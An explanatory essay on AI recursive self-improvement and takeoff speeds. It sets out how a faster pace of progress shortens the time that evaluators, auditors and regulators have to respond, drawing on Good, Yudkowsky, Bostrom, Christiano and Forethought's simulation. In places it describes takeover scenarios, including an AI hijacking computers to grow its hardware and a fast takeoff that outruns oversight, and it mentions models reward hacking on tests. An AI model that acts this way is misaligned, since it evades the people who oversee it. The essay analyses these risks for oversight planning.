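# How fast AI could improve itself, and what that means for oversight

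## Self-improving AI and the time overseers need

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, when no machine could attempt it. Today AI companies use their own models to write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. If that work makes AI improve faster, the people who oversee it (safety staff inside the companies, outside testers, auditors and regulators) have less time to notice what a new model can do and respond. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* on the subject that progress could become too fast for people to keep up with measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards.

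### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Building one starts with pretraining, in which engineers feed a neural network an enormous body of text and code and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to appear. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, puts the time to train a new leading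 model at about three months, and much less for later adjustments such as fine-tuning.

During both stages, researchers also try new algorithms and mixes of data on small models, then use what works in the big run. Once a trained model looks good enough, staff start using it in their own work, often while colleagues are still testing it. If the model is released to the public, that happens last.

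AI can now do much of this work, though unevenly. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, running infrastructure, monitoring training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so it is more informative when compared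 with the person's result than on its own.

The evidence on AI's research judgement is less clear. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Outside tests also found weaknesses. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that paper's gains. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had models design new evaluations for its researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. That test was part of an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant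 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which found overall that capabilities are improving quickly and that the improvement is getting harder to measure.

By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

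### Terms for the loop and its speed

Some writers, including AISI and Anthropic, reserve "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs its successor with no human help. A broader sense, which includes loops that may still involve people, is more useful for thinking about oversight, because these loops can shorten the time overseers have well before people are out of them. The broader sense still needs a limit, and Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, counts only gains that raise the capacity for further gains. An agent that tunes the same program a thousand times has not improved recursively if it is no better at tuning by the end. Wen surveyed the research and found systems that meet this criterion in limited settings, but none whose improvement reliably accelerates.

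In an intelligence explosion, self-improving AI makes years of progress in months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, this progress comes only from better algorithms, data and training methods, while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that is too fast for institutions to respond to. In the classic version, it takes hours or days.

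One way to measure AI progress is effective compute, the computation that goes into training multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Effective compute can therefore grow without new chips. In an example quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a model needs 100 units of compute to train. A fourfold improvement in efficiency lets a company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

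Another unit is the time horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A 12-hour time horizon means that the model has even odds on a task that would take 12 hours for a person new to the project, like a freelance contractor. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against the common misreading that the model works alone for 12 hours. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would.

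The speed-up is the current pace of AI progress divided by a stated earlier pace. It differs from labour uplift, which is how much more research work people get done with AI than without it. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff guessed that the uplift was fourfold, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures are compatible because some of the work does not get faster. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The project then takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of its original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. It can never become more than five times as fast, however much the 80% speeds up. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic,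 human review of code has become one of the slow parts.

### When, and how fast

Forecasts often fail to separate the date at which AI research no longer needs people from the pace of progress after that date. The following two forecasts cover only the date. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. In a simple forecasting model from METR, cited in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, AI does over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

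Noahpinion calls the evidence from current models about the speed of self-improvement unclear, and lists several reasons automation might not change the pace much. Compute for experiments could run short, each further improvement could take more research than the last, or skill at problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messy ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see Good's feedback loop already beginning and others who consider AI tools in a human-run laboratory about as dramatic as spreadsheets replacing paper.

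The date when AI research is automated and the speed-up that follows affect overseers differently. If automation comes early and the speed-up stays low, auditors can learn as they work. They would have years to prepare if it came late with a high speed-up, but very little time afterwards to do anything they had not prepared.

### Detecting, understanding, deciding, acting

Suppose a new model is much better than the last at breaking into computer systems. Response time is how long overseers need to detect that jump, understand it, decide what to do and act.

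Company staff are best placed to detect it, since they watch the training and use the model first. Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI are next, if the company gives them access. Their tests take time even when no one disputes the result. To measure a time horizon, METR has to arrange access, choose the software that lets the model use tools, and run each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. The runs take a day in theory, but equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to look for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating, so the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

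Understanding means working out what the score implies about harm, a job shared by evaluators, auditors and the company's own risk staff. It can take months. Lorica notes that METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and involved about 15 interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models as they stood on 15 July, but was not published until 5 November, 16 weeks later. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

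The company's executives and board make most of the decisions, since they can release a model, restrict it or stop training its successor. A regulator decides whether the law gives it grounds to step in. Evaluators can only advise, and AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers. Acting on a decision is also mainly the company's job, because its engineers are the ones who can add a safeguard, cut off access or halt a training run, whether or not a regulator has ordered it.

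All four steps have to fit inside the response window, the time between a capability jump and the point when it is too late to respond. The length of this window depends on the danger. For example, nobody can withdraw model weights once thieves have copied them, but a company can take a faulty public product offline at any time.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, while an audit checks whether a company's claims about itself are true and whether its practices meet a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor may run evaluations, but also needs evidence that testing a model can't provide, such as records of how the company allocates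 its compute, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

A model can do well in an evaluation even when an audit of its developer would find serious problems. An evaluator might correctly find that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks. An auditor might then discover that employees use a version without the refusals, or that managers overrode the company's own release policy. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one component as representative of the whole organisation.

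Audits take time, and their results become outdated. Companies keep changing their models and the software around them, so a conclusion that was accurate when the auditors reached it can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

### Progress during a response

The cost of a slow response depends on how fast AI is moving meanwhile:

progress during the response = speed-up × response time

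A 12-week response by overseers spans 24 weeks of progress at the former pace if AI progress doubles in speed, and 120 weeks if it becomes ten times as fast.

Suppose the former pace was a doubling of time horizons every four months, which is the recent trend that Anthropic cites. Starting from the 12-hour tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage, 24 weeks of progress at that pace would raise the horizon to about 31 hours. 120 weeks of progress would raise it to over 1,400 hours, most of a person's working year. The extrapolation is crude, but the gap between the two cases would still be large after substantial corrections.

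The formula can also be used to calculate how long overseers have. If they want to finish before more than 12 weeks' worth of progress goes by, they have 12 weeks at the former pace, but only a little over eight days if progress is 10 times faster. METR needs about eight days for one time-horizon measurement when things go well, which would leave no time to decide or act. AI can help overseers as well as developers. METR already uses language models to flag suspicious test runs, but people still check the flagged ones, and interviews and board meetings will be harder to speed up.

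This calculation assumes that the speed-up stays constant during the response. If it instead climbs evenly from 2 to 10 over the 12 weeks, the average is 6 and overseers end up 72 weeks behind. Someone who measured the pace on the first day would have predicted 24 weeks.

### Use inside the company before release

Oversight by anyone outside the company usually starts late, because the company can use a system internally before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is finished enough to do real work but has no customers. Without the user reports, independent tests, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a public release brings, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose or is legally required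 to.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says that companies already use models this way, sometimes for a long time before release, and that they may have strong reasons to keep their best future models permanently internal. The delay was fairly short for Mythos Preview. Anthropic was polling staff about their output with the model in March 2026, and METR added an early measurement of it to its public page on 8 May.

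The internal version can also be riskier than the public one. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. It may also change continuously, without numbered releases that would prompt new tests. Developers can use it to build the next model while outsiders are still waiting for the current one.

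Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they use internally, partly in public and partly in private reports to regulators. Until outsiders get such reports, their response time should include the weeks a model is in use before they learn of it. If a company uses a model for eight weeks before an outside team hears of it, and the team then needs 12 weeks to respond, the total response time is 20 weeks. At a speed-up of 10, that is equivalent to 200 weeks of progress at the former pace, 80 of them before the team starts work.

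## The original argument for a takeoff of hours or days

Decades before any machine could do AI research, a few writers argued that machines would overtake people soon after catching up with them. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The idea that this could take only hours or days came later, and it depends heavily on picturing AI as a program that improves itself by editing its own code.

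### Good and Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

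This argument implies that machines would design better machines, but not how quickly. A machine slightly better than the best engineers might need ten years to design its successor. Good expected an artificial neural network that learned from experience, rather as a child does, and he thought a machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He didn't assume that the machine would edit its own code. He wrongly expected ultraintelligence before the end of the twentieth century.

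The short timescales came from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He reasoned from a comparison with evolution, and admitted that he had only analogies to go on. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it, whereas people can imagine the result and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that thought faster than people to bring a similar speed-up, and to create more intelligent machines on ever shorter timescales. He thought the event that set this off might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that the human era could be over "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

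Vinge (2005) was more definite in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He said a soft takeoff would last years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would last perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious precursors, and might be impossible to plan for rationally. He hoped that tools for amplifying human intelligence would let researchers keep up.

### A program that rewrites itself

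Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a mechanism for a takeoff of hours or days in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected that AI would at some point "go FOOM", meaning that a single project would get far ahead of everyone else within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

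Suppose programmers give an AI the ordinary task of finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI has a memory algorithm of its own, so if it finds a better one, it can install that algorithm in its own code and start the next task with a better memory. People have never been able to improve their own brains this way. They invented writing and science, which helped them invent more, but their brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years.

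In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount every year, so total earnings follow a straight line, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on how much is already there:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

A self-rewriting AI's gains would compound at several levels at once, since better code would help it find further improvements. Yudkowsky thought such a process would either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate explosively. For it to grow at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow possibility he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

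A reader pointed out under the post that m can have any value. A bond that pays 7% doubles in about ten years, and the same equation would describe one that doubled every hour. Compounding alone therefore can't show that a takeoff would be fast. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he admitted he couldn't predict the trajectory. He answered that you can know a target is too small to hit without being able to calculate the path. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he considered that range narrow. But these figures don't help much unless we know how many operations an improvement takes.

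Yudkowsky's argument about spare hardware is stronger. An AI that was improving slowly could rent many computers, or break into poorly defended ones. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, that would be a big jump, and every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. Yudkowsky suggested that a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

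Yudkowsky also said that his argument didn't require a one-week takeoff and would also hold for one lasting two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. With a takeoff that long, the time outsiders have to respond depends mostly on when they find out.

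### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put the dispute in economic terms, asking how much extra mental work an AI gets back from the mental work it puts into improving itself. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

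For AI, a k below 1 would mean an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if an AI's improvement is only the logarithm of the work it puts in, 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of improvement (using base-10 logarithms). Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 produces 3.0013 units in the second round, and the third round produces less than a millionth of a unit more than that. With k slightly above 1, growth would speed up gradually as AI did more and more of the world's work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself expected k to be far above 1, because an AI could reinvest in faster processors, a larger brain and better algorithms, while people have never been able to upgrade their brains.

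His main illustration was the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch his instruments and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

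Yudkowsky argued that Fermi understood the reaction before he started it, but that nobody has a comparable theory of minds. The example also shows that speed depends on both returns and generation time, the time one full round of the loop takes. A program that edits its own code might complete a round in minutes.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

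rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is roughly how much effort each gain in intelligence takes.

Suppose each extra point of intelligence always takes 10 units of effort, and human researchers supply 10 units a month. On their own, they raise a system from 10 points to 22 in a year. Now suppose the system also contributes one unit of effort a month for every point of intelligence it has. In the first month, people and system together supply 20 units, which adds 2 points. The system then has 12 points, so in the second month they supply 22 units and add 2.2 points. Total effort keeps growing by 10% a month. The system reaches about 53 points after one year and 187 after two, whereas people working alone would have raised it to 34 in two years.

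The example starts at what Bostrom called the crossover, where the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. Even so, total effort takes about seven months to double. For it to double every day, recalcitrance would have to be roughly 200 times lower. Recalcitrance could also rise, and if it rose in proportion to total effort, the gain would stay at 2 points a month. The formula helps show what people disagree about, but Bostrom had no measurements to put into it. Later economic models have tried to supply some.

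He divided takeoffs by how long they last from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train experts and build new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply the institutions and security systems they already have, with little time for analysis or agreement |
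| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | At most, carry out simple actions that someone planned beforehand |

In the fast case, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." A fast takeoff would be over before METR could finish measuring a single time horizon. The outcome would depend almost entirely on preparations already made. Useful preparation would mean deciding which signals should stop a training run and giving a person or an automatic system the power to stop it.

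Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found his case for the faster speeds weak. Spare hardware and the stock of human writing could each give an AI only one sudden boost, and developers had probably already used both. That leaves a huge increase in optimisation power as the main reason to expect a fast takeoff.

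### Hanson's many small innovations

In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, and he asked why an investor would believe it. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse, hypertext and other tools in the 1960s, partly to get better at building tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its inventions never made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

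He thought the same was true of minds. In a later post he compared them to cities, which work well because people have got many details right. He doubted that any theory would let an AI redesign its own mind in one go, just as no theory would let a planner design a new city vastly better than New York. He also estimated that an AI would have to become more than twenty orders of magnitude more capable to go from unimportant to ruling the world. To do this in a week, it would have to grow far faster than anything in economic history. Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed his view. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it could build advanced nanotechnology.

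Hanson has been mostly right about how AI developed. In 2011 Yudkowsky still pictured a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement" after a few deep insights. Frontier models instead came from large companies that drew on published research, specialised chips and the writing of millions of people.

His objection gets weaker, though, when AI can produce the small innovations itself, as it has begun to do at Anthropic. A company that runs many thousands of copies of a model could have something like Hanson's community of tool builders inside its own data centres. The copies might do worse than a human community of the same size, because copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, but they wouldn't have to wait for outsiders to publish.

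Hanson gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad that someone was working on it. According to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, Hanson had also predicted rapid growth, with the world economy coming to double every one to twelve months.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, revived the case for gradual progress in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Companies will use the mediocre one because it is profitable, so progress will already be much faster when the excellent one arrives. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his later debate with Yudkowsky.

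Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon, so a mind might gain little ability until it crosses a threshold and then gain a great deal. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. AI developers do aim for useful abilities, and he expected them to find the intermediate steps that evolution had not favored.

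So far, events have fitted Christiano's account better. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code while still a poor judge of research directions. But this evidence comes from the period before AI can do all the research, and much of Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens afterwards. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

He counts a takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, while doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly describes a slow takeoff as one where output might grow by 10–30% a year before growth accelerates further.

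A takeoff that counts as slow under Christiano's test is slow only compared with one that takes days. If output grew by 19% a year for four years and then doubled in the fifth, the takeoff would pass the test, and the economy would have quadrupled in five years. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and brought it into force in August 2024. If a law proposed at the start of this example took as long, output would have grown by about three quarters before it took effect.

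The test is also a poor measure of what a given model can do. A company's models could become much better at cyberattacks within a few weeks, long before the change had any visible effect on world output. Overseers could therefore have little time to respond even during a slow takeoff. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

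### When improvement needs a training run

A reader called luzr raised a different objection in a 2008 comment on *Hard Takeoff*. To luzr, Yudkowsky seemed to assume that an AI's mind would be written in its code. Luzr expected the code to be fairly short and already well optimised, and the mind to be a vast network of learned numbers that even the AI would struggle to understand.

This is close to how frontier models turned out. Nobody knows how to make a model much smarter by rewriting its billions of trained numbers by hand. A large improvement usually takes a new training run, which Forethought estimates takes about three months for a new leading model. If every run made the model ten times as capable, which is a generous assumption, Yudkowsky's two to six orders of magnitude would take six to 18 months, and Hanson's twenty would take five years. To get the same gains within days, developers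 would have to find a much quicker way to train models.

Some improvements take far less time, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, and an AI could make these too. *Why AI may not foom* argues that such gains soon run out, since a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. This limit applies to doing a fixed task with less computation, but not to new training methods that give a model new abilities. Someone has to test a new method, though, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that scientific and engineering projects don't work on timescales of hours or days. An AI can plan and code an experiment quickly, but it still has to wait for the experimental model to train.

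A frontier model can't be built in a basement, as the original argument imagined, because training it takes a data centre and a large staff. That makes the whole project hard to keep secret, but a company can much more easily keep quiet about what the resulting model can do.

Yudkowsky's point about spare hardware is partly right. Thousands of hijacked home computers would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly. But once a model exists, copying it is quick, and each copy can work on a separate problem. An AI company could therefore add a lot of research labour in a day by running more copies on extra chips, even if the model hadn't improved.

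Good's original argument doesn't require an AI to edit itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes it as a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and applies the idea even where people still do almost all the work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, the loop depends on AI systems that take over the work of AI researchers. Yudkowsky's question about returns and his claim that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level also apply to this version.

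Preparation also matters in takeoffs much slower than Bostrom's fast case. METR's review of Anthropic took 16 weeks. If every review took that long, overseers would have to rely on earlier preparations in any takeoff shorter than about four months.

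## The Forethought simulation: years of progress in months

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used an economic model to simulate what happens once AI can do all AI research, with no new chips and no pauses for people to check the results. They estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year.

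Their work builds on an earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who asked whether a software intelligence explosion could happen. Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the research effort behind it had been growing. Software seemed to be improving faster, which in their model means that progress would keep accelerating as AI improved AI. Davidson and Houlden asked how fast and how far that progress would go.

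### When AI replaces every researcher

The simulation starts on the day an AI company begins using AI that can replace its whole research staff. For every human researcher, the company can run 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed from then on. The simulation counts the tools around a model as software, along with algorithms, data and training methods.

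Davidson and Houlden say software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. They estimate that software had recently been doubling every three months. They started from the research group Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency doubled every eight or nine months. They shortened this to six months to allow for improvements made after pretraining, and then to three because a more capable model is worth more than a second copy of the old one.

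### Why r has to be above 1

The equations come from a standard economic account of research, the semi-endogenous growth model. In this model research drives progress, but a constant amount of research produces slower and slower growth. Leaving out constants that only set the units, the equations are:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, which combines cognitive labour (L) with compute for experiments (C). In the last line, L equals S because AI now does the research, so better software means more or better researchers.

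The exponent α reflects how much labour matters relative to experiments. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply a value of 0.5, so doubling the labour without adding compute raises research effort by only about 41%. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel. At Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 52% faster. β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If it were zero, the same effort would always improve software by the same percentage. At 0.25, that percentage falls by about 16% each time software doubles.

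To see whether progress accelerates, put S in place of L, hold C fixed and divide by S. This gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = constant × S^(λα − β)

When software doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up only if λα is larger than β. The returns to software research, r, are λα/β, so this is the same as saying that r must be above 1. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα, which gives:

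next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Suppose p is 0.3 and AI has just made software progress eight times as fast, so that the first doubling takes 11 days instead of three months. If r is 2, the exponent is 0.3 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.15, and each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings take about 75 days and make software about 1,000 times better, and the next takes four days. If r is 0.6, the exponent is +0.2, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The first ten then take about 230 days, and the next takes 46.

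If r stayed at 2, the doublings would shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into 116 days. As Forethought has pointed out, the time for one round of the loop would also have to fall rapidly towards zero. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by limiting how good software can get. They subtract the same amount from r at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at that limit. Progress in the simulation can therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down.

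### Where the numbers come from

Davidson and Houlden gave each input a range:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to extra labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because the extra researchers share the same compute. Davidson and Houlden's equations give 15. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers contributes only 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10 when asked directly, and 28 when asked about each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI would probably have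 already made the easiest improvements.

Davidson and Houlden started their estimate of r with data on computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They raised the figure to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements after pretraining. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with larger hardware, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limit by then.

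The room for improvement is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the first AI able to replace all researchers would take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in 30 years of learning. They then guessed how much better a brain could learn with ideal teaching and a better design. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so each tenfold improvement counts as one year of progress at that pace.

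### Three years of progress in four months

A computer drew values from these ranges many times and ran the equations on each set. The results were:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden say to trust at most one significant figure, so these are about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. For scale, GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent, came out three years before ChatGPT. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

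The table shows years of overall progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that only half of recent progress came from software. Fitting three years of overall progress into one year therefore requires six years of software progress, or an average speed-up of six. The median run starts with a speed-up of eight, which would produce three years of overall progress in nine months even if it never increased. Around 60% of the starting speed-ups in the range are above six, which is close to the headline result. Much of that result therefore comes from the initial speed-up, and it depends less on r being above 1 than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests.

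The faster results are harder to reach. Fitting three years of AI progress into four months requires software progress to average 18 times its normal pace, and fitting ten years into one requires an average of 20 times. From the median starting speed-up, progress would have to accelerate a lot to reach these averages.

This is far slower than the hours or days of a classic hard takeoff, but still very fast for overseers. On these numbers, there is a 40% chance that AI could advance by three years or more in the time METR took to review Anthropic's risk report.

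All of these figures leave out pauses to understand what the AI has produced, make sure it is safe or assess legal risks. Davidson and Houlden are forecasting how fast the technology could advance if companies let it, and companies could choose to go slower. In the steady case above, three years of progress takes nine months. If the company halted the loop for a 16-week review after every tenfold gain in effective compute, the three reviews would add 48 weeks. The process would then take about 20 months, and the speed-up would fall from four times to 1.8 times.

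The simulation holds compute fixed, which makes its estimates of progress lower, since companies would probably keep buying chips. Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models hardly changed the results. Having AI take over research gradually raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, partly because they also used higher values for r and for the room left for improvement.

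### Running out of experiments

The most serious objection is that researchers can't tell which ideas work without testing them, and tests need compute. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but the same data centre, they might soon have to wait for chips to run their tests.

Two economists' terms help here. Labour and compute are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, sets out the objection with a formula that covers both cases:

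pace of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Set today's labour and compute both to 1, so that today's pace is also 1. When ρ is below zero, the labour term shrinks towards nothing as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ):

| ρ | Fastest possible pace with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

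Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a ρ of zero. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. If only researchers' effort mattered, they would consider a software-only explosion about as likely as not, based on Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, but they think experiments matter too. Experiment compute had been growing three to four times a year, and AI software had been improving at the same pace, faster than other kinds of software. They doubt that this is a coincidence. One estimate of how easily machines and workers replace each other in US manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With a value like that, they expect any explosion to end before software becomes ten times as efficient.

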